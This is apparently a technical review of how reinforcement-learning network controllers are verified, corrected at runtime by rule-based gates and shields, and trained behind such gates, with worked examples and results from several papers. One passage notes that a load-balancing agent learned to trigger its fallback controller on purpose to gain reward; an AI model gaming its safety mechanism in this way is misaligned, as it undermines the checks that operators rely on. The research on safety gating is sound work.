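An agent can stay within every stated limit, do well on average, and still perform badly under conditions that nobody has thought to test. Hè, Jin and Apostolaki point out in *Worst-Case Discovery and Runtime Protection for RL-Based Network Controllers* (2026) that further training on those conditions can fix the fault but also make the agent worse in ordinary traffic, because a neural network uses the same weights for all its inputs. The alternative is to leave the policy unchanged, find the conditions in which it fails, and add rules that correct its actions only there.

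### Why it is hard to prove a whole policy safe

A proof that the policy always behaves well would make corrections unnecessary. A neural network verifier takes a condition on the inputs and a requirement for the outputs, then searches for an input that meets the condition but produces an output that breaks the requirement. If it proves that no such input exists, the requirement holds for every input that meets the condition, including those that tests would miss.

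Verification is feasible for a single decision by a small network. Aurora, a congestion-control agent that decides how fast a sender should transmit data over the internet, uses a neural network with 30 inputs and one hidden layer of 48 neurons. Each hidden neuron is either on or off, with an output of zero when off, so the verifier has up to 2⁴⁸ combinations (about 280 trillion) to rule out, although it can discard most of them in large groups. A closed loop is much harder to verify because each action changes the measurements used for the next decision. To check five decisions in a row, the verifier needs five linked copies of the network, with 240 hidden neurons in total.

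*Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Amir, Schapira and Katz, 2021) made such proofs possible for a few small agents. Its tool, whiRL 2.0, uses a technique called k-induction, which searches for any run of k wrong decisions from any starting point. If there is no such run, the agent can never make k wrong decisions in a row, however long it operates. The technique needs no detailed model of the network, because it lets the next measurement take any value that the condition allows.

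The Aurora agent provably raises its rate at least once in every two decisions while conditions are excellent, and lowers it at least once in every five decisions while conditions are poor. The first proof took a few seconds and the second about 4.5 hours. In the second proof, "poor" means only that the sender transmits at least twice as fast as data arrives while latency stays low. The proof therefore does not apply to a congested link with a long queue, because latency there is high.

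Proofs can also show that an agent is faulty. DeepRM, an agent that schedules jobs on a computing cluster, should wait when no processors or memory are free. Amir and colleagues proved that when its queue is full of identical jobs, it always prefers starting the second job to waiting, even when none are free. They also trained several copies of Aurora to about the same average reward and found that the copies failed under different conditions, so an operator who retrains an agent has to verify it again.

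An error in writing down the property can invalidate the verification result. *Reinfier and Reintrainer* (2024) rechecks whiRL's properties for Aurora with its own verification tool and reports a different result. It attributes whiRL's error to an incorrectly encoded property.

Verifying larger agents is still impractical. Sage, a newer congestion-control agent, reads 69 values and runs inside the Linux networking software. Hè and colleagues consider it intractable to prove what throughput Sage achieves, because the proof would have to model the neural network, the operating system's packet timing and the queues over hundreds of round trips.

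### Verification in O-RAN

Work on O-RAN has used weaker checks. *Towards Achieving Energy Efficiency and Service Availability in O-RAN via Formal Verification* (2024) uses PRISM, a tool that calculates probabilities in a model, to evaluate a control policy before anyone develops the xApp. Phones in the model switch on and off at random but never move. The calculation covers only a simplified description of the policy, so it would not reveal faults in a neural network that later replaced that description.

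In *On AI Verification in Open RAN*, Soundrarajan, Fiandrino and colleagues (2025) check a slicing agent while it runs. They note that the complexity of formal verification grows exponentially with the number of time steps, so they use decision trees instead. The trees infer a user's slice from the user's bitrate, packet count and buffer size. If the inferred slice is wrong, the agent may be treating the user's actual slice differently from before. The trees inferred the correct slice for 82% of samples with an agent that maximises bitrate and 91% with one that keeps buffers short, and they are fast enough to run beside an xApp.

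This method tests for consistency, and Soundrarajan and colleagues acknowledge that it gives no formal guarantee. An agent that always gave the urgent slice 20 blocks instead of 30 could pass because its behavior would be consistent. An accuracy of 82% is also too low for deciding which actions to block, because blocking every mismatch would stop about one in five actions even if the agent had done nothing unusual.

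### Certificates during training

Canopy, a method for building congestion controllers, uses verification during training to improve the policy. The agent sets the congestion window, the amount of data a sender may have in transit. Canopy's two main requirements are that the window must not grow after a period of long queueing delays and must not shrink after a period of short ones.

At each training step, the software passes a whole range of possible delays through the neural network and calculates a range that is certain to contain all the resulting window changes. Suppose the delays are long and the calculated changes run from −4 to +1 packets. Four-fifths of that range meets the requirement, so the verifier's score is 0.8. A score of 1 is a certificate that the requirement holds for every delay in the range. The training reward combines this score with the ordinary one:

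$$r_{\text{total}} = (1-\lambda)\, r + \lambda\, r_{\text{verifier}}$$

With λ at 0.25, Canopy's controllers fully met a requirement in 50–71% of decisions, 1.8 to 6.5 times as often as a controller trained without certificates. Raising λ to 0.75 cut high-end delays by a further 42% but lowered the use of available bandwidth by about 10%. Such certificates therefore make good behaviour more common but do not guarantee it. A missing certificate does not prove a fault either, because the calculated range can include changes the agent would never make.

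Canopy does not help an operator whose policy is fixed, because it works by training. Hè and colleagues add that Canopy's requirements are specific to congestion control, so another task would need new requirements.

### ReGuard's search for avoidable losses

ReGuard, the system that Hè and colleagues built, treats the trained policy as a black box. It runs the policy in a simulator or emulator and searches for conditions in which a conventional method would have done much better. The size of this gap is called regret:

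$$R(e) = \max_{\pi' \in \Pi} J(\pi';e) - J(\pi;e)$$

Here e is a sequence of network conditions, such as the bandwidth at each step, π is the trained policy, Π is a set of comparison methods, and J is the expected total reward. Suppose that the best conventional method scores 80 and the agent scores 50 in a busy hour, and that they score 5 and 3 during an outage. A search for the agent's lowest score would pick the outage, although no method could have done much better. ReGuard would pick the busy hour, where the regret is 30, compared with 2 during the outage.

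A second reinforcement learning agent runs the search by choosing the conditions step by step, and its reward is the regret. The operator can restrict the search to realistic conditions, for example by capping packet loss. Every method faces the same conditions but has its own copy of the queues and connections, so one method's decisions cannot affect another's result.

Hè and colleagues tested ReGuard on three agents. They compared Sage with three widely used rule-based congestion controllers, BBR, Cubic and NewReno, and Park, which assigns jobs to ten servers of different speeds, with simple rules such as choosing the server that would finish the job first. Pensieve, the video-streaming agent, faced a harder comparison with software that tries every combination of quality levels for the next few pieces of video and picks the best. That software uses the actual future bandwidth, which no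 real video player can know, so some of Pensieve's measured loss was unavoidable in practice.

### From bad runs to correction rules

ReGuard then compares the agent's actions with those of the best conventional method to find out which decisions caused the loss. It labels a state "back off" if the agent was too aggressive, "push harder" if it was too cautious, and "abstain" if the comparison is unclear or the loss is small. According to the paper's text, a state counts as risky only if the whole run had high regret and the conventional method does better from that state onward. The published formula contains only the first condition, so it would count every state in a high-regret run as risky.

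The software then looks for simple threshold rules that predict the labels. It sets the thresholds from normal traffic. For example, one threshold is the level that packet loss exceeds only 5% of the time. One rule for Sage predicts the label "push harder" when loss has jumped above that level, latency is in its lowest quarter, and the delivery rate is in its lowest tenth. This combination suggests that Sage has slowed down too much, because a congested link would normally have higher latency.

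While the network runs, the gate checks the rules against the current state and changes the action only if one applies. For Sage, whose action a is a number that scales the sending rate, the correction is:

$$a^{\text{prot}} = \begin{cases} a & \text{abstain} \\ \text{clip}(a-\Delta,\; a_{\min},\; a_{\max}) & \text{back off} \\ \text{clip}(a+\Delta,\; a_{\min},\; a_{\max}) & \text{push harder} \end{cases}$$

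The clip function keeps the result between the lowest and highest permitted actions. If the maximum is 1 and the step Δ is 0.1, "push harder" changes 0.3 to 0.4 and 0.95 to 1. The correction has a fixed size, so it can be too small. If the agent in the running example gives the urgent slice 20 blocks and Δ is 5, the slice gets 25 blocks, 5 fewer than it needs, whereas projection would have added the full 10.

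Park and Pensieve choose from lists of actions, so the rules limit the options instead. In the conditions that ReGuard found, Park sent 76% of jobs to one slow server, although at least one fast server was idle at 98% of decisions. One rule detects when a small job arrives while the slow server is backed up and a fast one has room. Other rules determine which servers are allowed. If Park's choice is not allowed, the gate uses the allowed server that Park ranked highest.

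Correcting the worst faults can reveal others, so ReGuard searches again with the corrected agent. It adds the new cases to the old ones and relearns all the rules from scratch, which avoids conflicts between old rules and new patches.

### Results on three agents

ReGuard's first round of rules removed most of the loss in all three tasks:

| Agent | Mean gap found | Mean gap in normal traffic | Share of found gap removed | Normal gap with rules | Normal gap after retraining, worst case |
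|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sage | 63.8% | 1.7% | 80.0% | 33.4% smaller | About 15 times as large |
| Park | 43.5% | 0.3% | 79.1% | 36.1% smaller | 81.1% larger |
| Pensieve | 4.84 (log scale) | 1.09 (log scale) | 85.0% | 18.7% smaller | 24.3% larger |

The paper's abstract gives a loss of 43–64% for each of the three agents, but that range covers only Sage and Park, because the paper measures Pensieve's gap on a logarithmic scale. The abstract also gives ReGuard's advantage over the best competing search method as 57% to 6 times, which again appears to leave out Pensieve. The results section gives 1.6 to 7 times, which matches the detailed figures of 1.6 for Sage, 6.2 for Park and 7.0 for Pensieve.

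Some of Pensieve's failures hardly matter in practice. In one case, the link carried only 0.001 megabits per second, and Pensieve chose the highest video quality while the comparison method chose the lowest. At that speed, a four-second piece of video takes nearly five hours to download at the highest quality and 20 minutes at the lowest, and no viewer would wait for either. The reward deducts 4.3 points for each second of stalling, so the two choices differ by about 69,000 points, roughly the mean gap that the search found. Searching by regret excludes conditions in which every method does equally badly, but it can still favour conditions in which every method is useless and one scores lower. Setting a minimum bandwidth in the search would prevent this.

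The choice of reward also affects what counts as a failure. When the bandwidth of one link fell from 150 to 5 megabits per second, Sage cut its congestion window from 261 packets to 11 and took about 9 seconds to regain half its earlier size. BBR regained half of its earlier window in 0.05 seconds and soon reached 1,342 packets, which would take about three seconds to cross the link if it stayed at 5 megabits per second. The reward gives throughput a weight of 0.60 and latency 0.25, so it favours BBR's faster recovery, but an operator with latency-sensitive traffic might prefer Sage's slower one. The reward also does not measure fairness between connections, so the tests do not show whether making Sage more aggressive would take bandwidth from other users.

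In normal traffic, the rules slightly improved all three agents, whereas retraining could make them worse. The percentages exaggerate the difference for Park, whose normal gap would fall from 0.29% to about 0.19% with the rules and rise to 0.53% after the worst retraining. For Sage, a fifteenfold increase would bring the gap to about 25%, a serious loss. The comparison may be unfair to retraining, because Hè and colleagues fine-tuned Sage on recordings of its own behaviour in the difficult conditions, while the rules drew on what BBR and the other conventional methods did there. Fine-tuning on the better decisions might have been more effective.

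The rules also helped, though unevenly, in difficult conditions found by other search methods. For Sage, they removed 90–99% of the gap in conditions found by two of those methods. In conditions found by a third method, Indago, they removed only 22% of Pensieve's gap and 36% of Park's.

A stricter test is to search for new failures in the corrected agent. After one round of rules, the search still found a mean gap of 15.3% for Sage. After two rounds, the gap was 3.8%, and a third round made almost no difference. Park's gap fell from 33.5% to 2.4% over three rounds. The paper does not explain why this test started from 33.5% instead of the 43.5% in the main results. Pensieve's gap fell from 4.84 to 1.24 on the logarithmic scale, close to its level in normal traffic.

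Checking the rules added an average of less than a millisecond to Sage's decision time, which stayed at about half of its 10-millisecond interval. The paper reports only average decision times, so it does not show how often a slow decision would miss the deadline.

### What ReGuard's guarantee covers

The paper includes a formal bound on how close the search comes to the worst case:

$$R(\tilde e) \;\ge\; \max_{e} R(e) - \varepsilon - \delta(e^{*})$$

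Here ẽ is the set of conditions that the search found, and e* is the set with the highest regret. The error ε is how far the search falls short of the best result it could have found, and δ is how far the best conventional method falls short of the ideal comparison. If the search finds a regret of 60 and the two errors add up to at most 10, no conditions in the searched range have a regret above 70.

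This bound applies to the failures that the search finds and does not show that the correction rules work. The size of the errors in practice is also unknown. Hè and colleagues state that the theorem does not guarantee that a particular learning algorithm will search well enough. In principle, an operator could search the corrected agent again and use the same bound to put an upper limit on its remaining loss, but only if the value of each error were known.

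Even a perfect search would measure regret, the performance lost relative to the best conventional method, rather than whether the agent violates a limit. Suppose the urgent slice's latency must not exceed 6 milliseconds. If the agent produces 7.8 milliseconds and the best conventional method 7.5, both violate the limit, but the regret is small, so ReGuard would have little to correct. An agent can also have high regret without violating any limit, for example by leaving half of a link unused. An operator with hard limits would still need a gate that checks them. That gate should come after the correction rules, because a rule such as "push harder" can turn an acceptable action into one that breaks a limit.

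### DeRAN's two-stage shield

Unlike ReGuard, which keeps the neural network, DeRAN replaces it with a copy that people can read. *Demystifying Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) applies DeRAN to network slicing and to handover, the decision to move a phone from one cell to another. Engineers first define a few concepts, such as the stress on the urgent slice or the load on a cell. Software learns to calculate each concept from the raw measurements, then searches for short formulas or if-then rules that reproduce the trained agent's decisions. One handover rule moves a phone if the other cell's signal score is better by more than 0.12 and that cell's load score is below 0.47.

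The copy imitates the agent without checking any limits, so DeRAN passes the copy's actions through a shield. The shield's first stage corrects violations that a formula can detect, such as slice shares that add up to more blocks than the cell has. If the copy proposes (20, 75, 10) in a cell with 100 blocks, scaling every share down gives about (19, 71, 10). This allocation fits the cell but takes another block from the urgent slice.

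The second stage deals with harm that depends on how the network responds. A small neural network estimates the risk that the corrected action will lead to poor throughput or delay over the next few steps. If the risk is too high, the shield searches a record of past decisions that kept service within the operator's tolerance. It repeats the action taken in the most similar conditions, as measured by the concepts. In the example, it might repeat (35, 55, 10) from an earlier evening with similar traffic. This replaces a single decision and needs no second controller, unlike switching to a fallback controller.

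Lu and colleagues tested DeRAN on an indoor 5G network with commercial radio units and 14 smartphones, with a decision every half second. The slicing results show what each stage contributed. A violation here means that a user's throughput or delay missed its target in one step:

| Version | Throughput violations | Delay violations | Reward relative to the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 7.4% | 1.5% | 100% |
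| Copy with no shield | 17.6% | 15.8% | 62% |
| Copy with rule correction only | 6.8% | 10.7% | 75% |
| Copy with reuse of past decisions only | 12.0% | 5.9% | 76% |
| Copy with both stages | 3.6% | 0.6% | 78% |

Copying the agent made service much worse, but adding the shield made it better than the original agent's. Neither stage alone matched the original agent on both measures. The full version still had a lower reward, probably because it used more resource blocks. The reward favours using few blocks, and since there were fewer violations, there is no other obvious reason for the drop. However, the violation rates do not measure how far each target was missed, so larger misses could also have contributed.

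The first stage does not apply to the handover task, because the only choices are to switch cells or stay. Reusing past decisions reduced the 99th-percentile delay across steps from 265 to 135 milliseconds, compared with 172 for the original agent. Without this reuse, the copy sometimes moved phones back and forth between cells under heavy load. The copy also made decisions much faster than the agent's neural network. In the slicing task, its 99th-percentile decision time was 0.27 milliseconds, compared with 3.8 for the agent.

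The experiments did not include a shielded version of the original agent, which had far fewer violations than the unshielded copy. Shielding the original might have kept more of the reward while also reducing violations, but the operator would lose the readable formulas.

The record of past decisions is also least useful in unfamiliar conditions. The published method always uses the closest match, however distant it is. If a stadium event brings ten times the usual traffic, the closest match may be an ordinary busy evening, and an allocation that worked then could leave the urgent slice far short of the resources it needs. Setting a distance limit and using a trusted controller for cases beyond it would fix this.

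## How an agent learns when its actions are overridden

When a gate changes the actions of an agent that is still learning, it also changes what the agent learns from. In the running example, the agent proposes 20 blocks for the urgent slice, the gate executes 30, and the network returns a reward. The reward results from the 30 blocks, but the agent chose 20, so the designer has to decide which action to credit with the reward.

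Most experiments on this question use simulated control tasks and robots. They show how learning behind a gate can succeed or fail, but their figures do not predict results on a communication network.

### Four ways to record an overridden action

*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) lists four options for what the agent records: its proposal, the executed action, its proposal with a penalty subtracted from the reward, or both the executed action and the penalised proposal. In every case, the reward comes from the action the network applied.

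Many agents keep an estimate Q of the future reward for each action in each state. After every step, they update it:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\big[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,\big]$$

The learning rate α sets how far one result moves the estimate. For simplicity, let α be 0.5 and γ be 0, so that only the immediate reward counts. Suppose the agent's early estimates are 8 for giving the urgent slice 20 blocks and 5 for giving it 30. The true rewards are −4 for 20 blocks, because the slice would miss its latency limit, and 6 for 30. The agent proposes 20, the gate executes 30, and the reward is 6, or 5 if the designer uses a penalty.

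| What the agent records | New estimate for 20 blocks | New estimate for 30 blocks | Next proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal | 7 | 5 | 20 |
| Executed action | 8 | 5.5 | 20 |
| Proposal with penalty | 4.5 | 5 | 30 |
| Both | 4.5 | 5.5 | 30 |

An agent that records only its proposals never learns that 20 blocks is harmful. Its estimate for 20 falls towards 6, the reward for the 30 blocks that the gate always allocates instead. Its estimate for 30 also approaches 6 once the agent tries that action. The tie does no harm while the gate is in place, because both proposals lead to the same allocation. If the operator removes the gate, the agent may well choose 20 and receive a reward of −4.

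This agent learns even less when only the executed action is recorded. The gate never executes 20, so the estimate for 20 stays at 8 however long the agent trains. Without the gate, the agent would choose 20 at its next decision. But this result depends on the starting estimates. If both had started at 0, the estimate for 30 would have risen to 3 after one update, and the agent would have switched to 30 without learning anything about 20.

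With the penalty, the agent learns to prefer 30. Its estimate for 20 falls towards 1, the reward of 6 minus the penalty of 5. That is low enough for the agent to avoid 20, but still far above the true value of −4. The agent could learn the true value only by executing 20, which the gate is meant to prevent.

Any positive penalty would eventually work in this example, because both proposals lead to the same allocation. The penalty has to be larger when the gate's substitute is better than anything the agent can yet propose. Mao and colleagues' load balancer had this problem early in training, when the agent could gain by triggering the fallback on purpose.

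### Different mistakes with the same result

A fixed penalty does not show the agent which way to improve. Suppose the agent proposes (20, 70, 10) and later (10, 80, 10). Projection turns both into (30, 60, 10), so both earn the same reward, although the first is closer to being safe. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) calls this action aliasing. It is a problem for agents that learn through small adjustments, because they follow the slope of the reward, which is flat here. A penalty of 0.1 for each missing block restores the slope, since the proposal with 20 blocks then loses 1 and the proposal with 10 loses 2.

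The effect of aliasing depends on where the designer places the gate. If the designer treats the gate as part of the network being controlled, the agent learns the gate's effects from experience, and the learning algorithm needs no changes. If the projection is instead the last layer of the agent's own neural network, the training software calculates how a small change in the proposal would change the executed action. The gate executes (30, 60, 10) whether the agent proposes (20, 70, 10) or (21, 69, 10), so the calculated change is zero in the direction the agent needs to move.

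Markgraf and colleagues proved that, under mild assumptions, the best achievable value is the same whether the projection is inside or outside the agent. In their experiments, aliasing was more harmful when the projection was inside. With suitable remedies, such as an added penalty, placing it inside matched or outperformed placing it outside in a range of tasks.

### A gate that costs nothing in the long run

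*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that an ideal gate does not limit how well an agent can eventually perform, contrary to what many researchers have assumed.

The theorem uses the largest set of states from which the agent can still avoid failure forever, much like the winning region of a shield. An action is safe if it is certain to keep the system in this set. A perfect gate φ leaves safe proposals unchanged and replaces unsafe ones with safe actions. The theorem does not restrict which safe action the gate substitutes, so it could use the nearest one, a random one or one chosen by a trusted controller.

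The filtered decision process is the original problem with the gate built in:

$$P_\varphi(s' \mid s,a) = P\big(s' \mid s,\varphi(s,a)\big), \qquad r_\varphi(s,a) = r\big(s,\varphi(s,a)\big)$$

Here P is the probability of each next state and r is the reward. For the agent, this is an ordinary learning problem in which proposing 20 blocks leads to the results that 30 blocks would give.

The proof compares this process with one in which the agent may choose only safe actions. For any estimate V of later rewards, the best value available in a state is the same in both:

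$$\sup_{a \in A}\Big\{ r\big(s,\varphi(s,a)\big) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[V(s') \mid s,\varphi(s,a)\big] \Big\} = \sup_{a \in A_{\text{safe}}(s)}\Big\{ r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[V(s') \mid s,a\big] \Big\}$$

The symbol sup stands for the highest value that the actions can reach or approach. The two sides are equal because the gate executes only safe actions, and it executes any safe action the agent proposes.

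Repeating this calculation, with each result as the new V, leads to the same answer from any starting estimate, because each repetition shrinks the largest difference between two estimates to at most γ times its previous size. Both problems use the same calculation, so they have the same best achievable value.

A policy receives the same reward in the filtered process as its executed actions receive in the original one. An agent that gets close to the highest possible reward with the gate in place is therefore equally close to the best safe policy, as long as the gate remains. The theorem also guarantees that training is safe throughout and that algorithms proven to converge on ordinary problems still converge.

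The theorem's benchmark is the best policy that never fails, so an agent free to starve the urgent slice might still earn more reward. The theorem covers only the eventual result, not the speed of learning, so it is consistent with the slight delay in convergence that Ericsson saw in its tilt experiments.

### Whether networks meet the conditions

A perfect gate has to rule out failure completely. If failure means exceeding a latency limit, no action is strictly safe, because traffic is random and a large enough burst can break the limit under any allocation. The theorem then does not apply. The operator can instead define failure as giving the urgent slice fewer than 30 blocks. A gate can enforce that rule perfectly, but the rule only approximates the latency in the customer's contract. A gate that predicts latency, such as SafeSlice's, checks something closer to what the contract specifies,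 but it makes errors.

The gate must also pass every safe action. Safety margins violate this condition by design. A fallback that keeps control for the rest of the day, as OnSlicing's does, also violates it because it blocks all of the agent's later proposals, even safe ones.

An over-strict gate can reduce an agent's reward by blocking safe actions. Suppose that at night an agent can leave a radio carrier on, for a reward of 4, or switch it off to save energy, for a reward of 10. Both actions are safe because there is little traffic, but the gate is set for daytime traffic and always keeps the carrier on. Counting only night-time decisions, with a discount factor γ of 0.9, always switching off would give a total discounted reward of 10 / (1 − 0.9) = 100. With this gate, the agent receives 4 whichever action it proposes, so its total is only 40. More training does not help, because the agent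 never observes the result of switching off.

Penalizing the agent for blocked proposals would add to the problem. The agent would learn not to propose switching off, so if the operator later corrected the gate, the agent would have to rediscover the action by exploring.

The theorem also requires that the rules governing the network, the rewards and the gate stay the same over time. In practice, traffic grows, operators tighten latency limits, and some gates, such as Hussain and colleagues', adjust their own margins. Designers can handle regular changes by adding the time of day to the agent's state, and margin changes by adding the current margin. Neither addition helps with unforeseen changes.

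Training also has to start in a safe state, which an operator cannot ensure when switching on an agent in a congested cell. In *FAITH*, Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026) trained a gate for robots that, when it finds no safe action, moves towards the one with the least predicted harm. They apply the theorem by Oh and colleagues to an ideal version of their design, but state that the theorem gives no guarantee for the gate they deploy, a neural network that only approximates the ideal one.

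The remaining conditions are easier to meet. Rewards must have an upper and a lower limit, which a designer can impose. The agent must also explore enough of the safe actions for its learning algorithm to converge.

Oh and colleagues tested two approximate gates with a simulated car that had to reach a goal or follow a circle without hitting anything. One gate simulated up to 100 steps ahead and allowed an action only if the car could still stop afterwards. It led to no violations in five training runs per task. Its agents matched an agent without a gate on the goal task and earned clearly more reward on the circle task. The other gate used a learned estimate of safety and allowed some violations, though fewer than two methods that had no gate.

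The count of zero violations covers only the training of the driving agent. To build the gates, the researchers first trained a safety controller in the simulator for two million steps, 13 to 20 times as many as they used to compare the agents. The car was also a favourable case because it is safe once it stops. A network has no equivalent safe state, because users keep sending traffic whatever the controller does.

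### Replacement, projection and masking compared

Krasowski and colleagues compared projection with two other types of gate on two simulated tasks, balancing a pendulum and holding a drone steady. Replacement swapped each unsafe action for a random safe one, and masking worked like a pre-shield. All three gates used the same precomputed set of safe states. The researchers trained five types of agent with ten random seeds each, and no agent with a gate broke a limit.

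On the drone task, replacement had the highest average reward and intervened least. For example, among agents that used the SAC algorithm and recorded their proposals, projection changed 52% of actions after training and replacement changed 5%. Krasowski and colleagues observed that projection often left few safe actions for the next step, because it moves unsafe actions only to the edge of the safe set, and that small numerical errors left some projections without a solution. They advise against projection unless the designer already has a suitable set of equations for it.

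This ranking may not hold for networks. A random safe allocation could be (80, 10, 10), which meets both minimums in the running example but leaves broadband with a tenth of the capacity. Substituting a trusted controller's action and adding a penalty was also among the best methods in the tests, and would suit a network better. The masking method for numerical actions needs a fixed range for each number, independent of the others, so it fits poorly when slices share 100 blocks.

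What the agent recorded also made a large difference for some algorithms. The table shows results for the drone with random replacement. Rewards closer to zero are better, and the percentages are intervention rates after training.

| What the agent recorded | PPO: reward | PPO: interventions | TD3: reward | TD3: interventions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal | −0.39 | 23% | −0.19 | 12% |
| Proposal with penalty | −0.28 | 10% | −0.21 | 13% |
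| Executed action | −0.43 | 86% | −0.18 | 7% |
| Both | −0.36 | 41% | −0.21 | 6% |

PPO assumes that the recorded actions came from the agent's current policy. Recording the gate's actions breaks this assumption, and the PPO agent ended up proposing unsafe actions at most steps. TD3 can learn from another controller's actions, and its rewards differed by no more than the variation between runs.

Averaged over all five types of agent, the penalty gave the highest reward and the fewest interventions, with both replacement and projection. A constant penalty was enough in these tasks, but Krasowski and colleagues warn that others may need more careful tuning, because an agent can exploit a badly designed reward.

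### Training with the gate or adding it afterwards

An operator could train an agent in a simulator without the gate and add the gate only on the live network. *Safety Filtering While Training* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2024) compared this approach with training with the gate in place. A simulated drone had to fly a figure of eight in five seconds. The permitted area was 5% smaller than the figure, so an agent that followed the path exactly would leave the permitted area.

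The gate used a model of the drone to look 20 steps ahead and made the smallest correction that kept a safe path available. Agents that trained with the gate recorded the actions they proposed and lost reward in proportion to the square of each correction's size. They started every episode from a state where the gate could find a safe path. The researchers trained five PPO agents for each version. The highest possible return was 250.

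| Training | Return with gate | Return without gate | Training steps that broke a limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gate, no penalty | 200 | 222 | 82.8% |
| No gate, best penalty for violations | 210 | 222 | 67.0% |
| Gate, penalty weight 0.1 | 213 | 11 | 0.23% |
| Gate, penalty weight 1 | 214 | 31 | 0.22% |
| Gate, penalty weight 10 | 211 | 211 | 0.22% |
| Gate, penalty weight 100 | 202 | 202 | 0.22% |

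Adding a gate to an agent that had trained with neither a gate nor a penalty lowered its return by about 10%. Training with the gate recovered more than half of this loss. But the best version trained with the gate was only 4 points ahead of the best version trained without it, and returns typically varied by about 14 points. The gate much more clearly reduced violations during training. The few that remained occurred because the researchers had softened the limits so that the gate could always find a solution.

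Training with the gate also made the flight smoother. With a penalty weight of 1, the drone's commands changed less than half as fast as those of the agent trained without a gate or penalty. An agent that has not adapted to its gate can keep proposing actions beyond the limit, and the corrections make the drone jerk back and forth.

Agents that trained behind the gate and started from safe states needed 2.5 times fewer steps to reach a return of 200. However, each training step took about five times as long with the gate, so the method did not save computing time.

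The researchers then flew trained agents on a real drone, five flights for each version, on a longer course with a maximum return of 375. The best agent trained with the gate averaged 316, compared with 264 for an agent trained without a gate or penalty. An agent trained without the gate but with a penalty for violations reached 312. An agent could therefore get most of the improvement without the gate if it learned about the limits in another way. All the training took place in simulation, so these flights did not test learning on real hardware.

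Zhang and colleagues found a larger benefit with a simulated car that had to drive in a circle. Agents that trained through the gate had an average return of 19.2, compared with 9.0 for agents that did not adapt to it. This test used only three seeds per version. It had no penalty, so adapting to the gate can help even when the reward does not include safety.

### Biased updates when another controller takes over

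A trusted controller often acts for many steps in a row, which causes a further problem for algorithms such as PPO. These algorithms make an action more likely if it led to a better result than expected. If the software treats the controller's actions as the agent's own, it adjusts the agent for choices the agent never made, which biases the updates.

The usual correction, importance sampling, weights each result by the agent's probability of choosing the action divided by the other controller's probability of choosing it. Many trusted controllers always choose the same action in the same state, so when actions are continuous, they have no probability density to divide by and the ratio is undefined.

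Daneshmand and colleagues proved that the software can avoid the ratio by leaving out the trusted controller's steps while keeping their rewards:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(\sum_{t} \mathbb{1}[s_t \in M]\;\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\Big)\, R\Big]$$

The left side is the direction to change the agent's parameters θ to raise the expected reward J. M is the set of states in which the agent acts, and R is the total reward, including rewards earned under the trusted controller. The sum leaves out the trusted controller's steps because changing θ does not change how that controller acts.

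The theorem requires the switch to depend only on the state, for example on whether a queue exceeds 100 packets. It does not directly cover a gate that inspects each proposed action. With such a gate, the agent can record the actions it proposes and treat the gate as part of the network. Markgraf and colleagues note that this preserves the learning algorithm's existing guarantees.

In tests with three simulated robots, removing the bias was not enough on its own. With only this change, a simulated cheetah earned less reward than with any other version of the method, including the biased one. Leaving out the recovery steps had also removed much of the information about states near the edge of the safe region. The complete method made up for this by estimating the values of those states better and by imitating successful recoveries.

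The biased version had 3 to 11 times as many falls as the complete method, but it also lacked these additions, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the bias. It earned a competitive or higher reward on two of the three robots. The bias gives network operators a reason to check how their training software records takeovers, but the tests do not show how much harm it would do.

### Dependence on the gate

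In the drone experiments, some agents came to depend heavily on the gate. Those trained with penalty weights of 0.1 and 1 had the highest returns with the gate, but their returns fell to 11 and 31 without it. A stronger penalty preserved the agent's ability to fly the course without the gate. With a weight of 10, the average return was the same either way, though about 3 points lower than the smaller weights gave with the gate. But every agent broke limits when the researchers removed the gate, even the one with a weight of 100.

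In experiments by Daneshmand and colleagues, robots differed in how much they still needed their recovery controllers after training. The four-legged Ant learned to manage largely without its unreliable controller. In a test with the controller switched off, it fell 90 times, while an agent trained without one fell 939 times. Another four-legged robot, a model of the Unitree Go1, still needed its recovery controller in about 5% of steps at the end of training and earned less reward without it.

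Operators can address this worry by keeping the gate permanently. Both Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues and Daneshmand and colleagues assume that they will, and the theorem by Oh and colleagues requires it. Users then experience only the combined behaviour of the agent and the gate, so a penalty strong enough to make the agent independent of the gate would lower performance for no immediate benefit.

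This is convincing only if the gate always works, and Ciena's passthrough mode and the bug in Facebook's audit tool show that it may not. An operator might also move a trained agent to a cell with a different gate. An agent that had recorded only its proposals could then give the urgent slice 20 blocks, because it had never learned to prefer 30.

If only the gate can send commands to the network, and a trusted controller takes over when the gate fails, a failure lowers performance without exposing users to the agent's unchecked actions. This setup does not protect users when a running gate wrongly approves an action, so a penalty during training is still useful where a small loss of performance is acceptable.

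## Measuring what a gate prevents and what it costs

An operator who keeps a gate permanently needs to know how much harm it prevents and how much it reduces performance. Counting violations is not enough, because a gate can prevent every violation by blocking almost all of the agent's actions.

### What to count

A test should record the proposed action and the executed action at every decision. The unsafe proposal rate is the share of proposals that would break a limit if the network applied them. The unsafe execution rate is the share of executed actions that break a limit. The intervention rate is the share of proposals that the gate changes or blocks.

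A gate can make two kinds of mistake about a proposal. A false block occurs when the gate intervenes on a proposal that would have been safe. A missed harm is an unsafe proposal that the gate lets through. Unsafe executed actions include missed harms and any substitutes that turn out to be unsafe.

An evaluation needs to compare the gated agent's performance with that of the same agent without a gate, to measure how much the gate reduces performance, and with that of the trusted rule alone, to determine whether the agent is worth using at all.

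In this invented example, an agent makes 1,000 proposals, of which 50 are unsafe. The gate replaces each blocked proposal with a trusted rule's action, which is always safe. A safe action by the agent earns a reward of 10, the rule's action earns 7, and an unsafe action earns 0.

| Controller | Interventions | False blocks | Unsafe executed actions | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent without a gate | 0 | 0 | 50 | 9.50 |
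| Agent with a selective gate | 68 | 20 | 2 | 9.78 |
| Agent with a strict gate | 990 | 940 | 0 | 7.03 |
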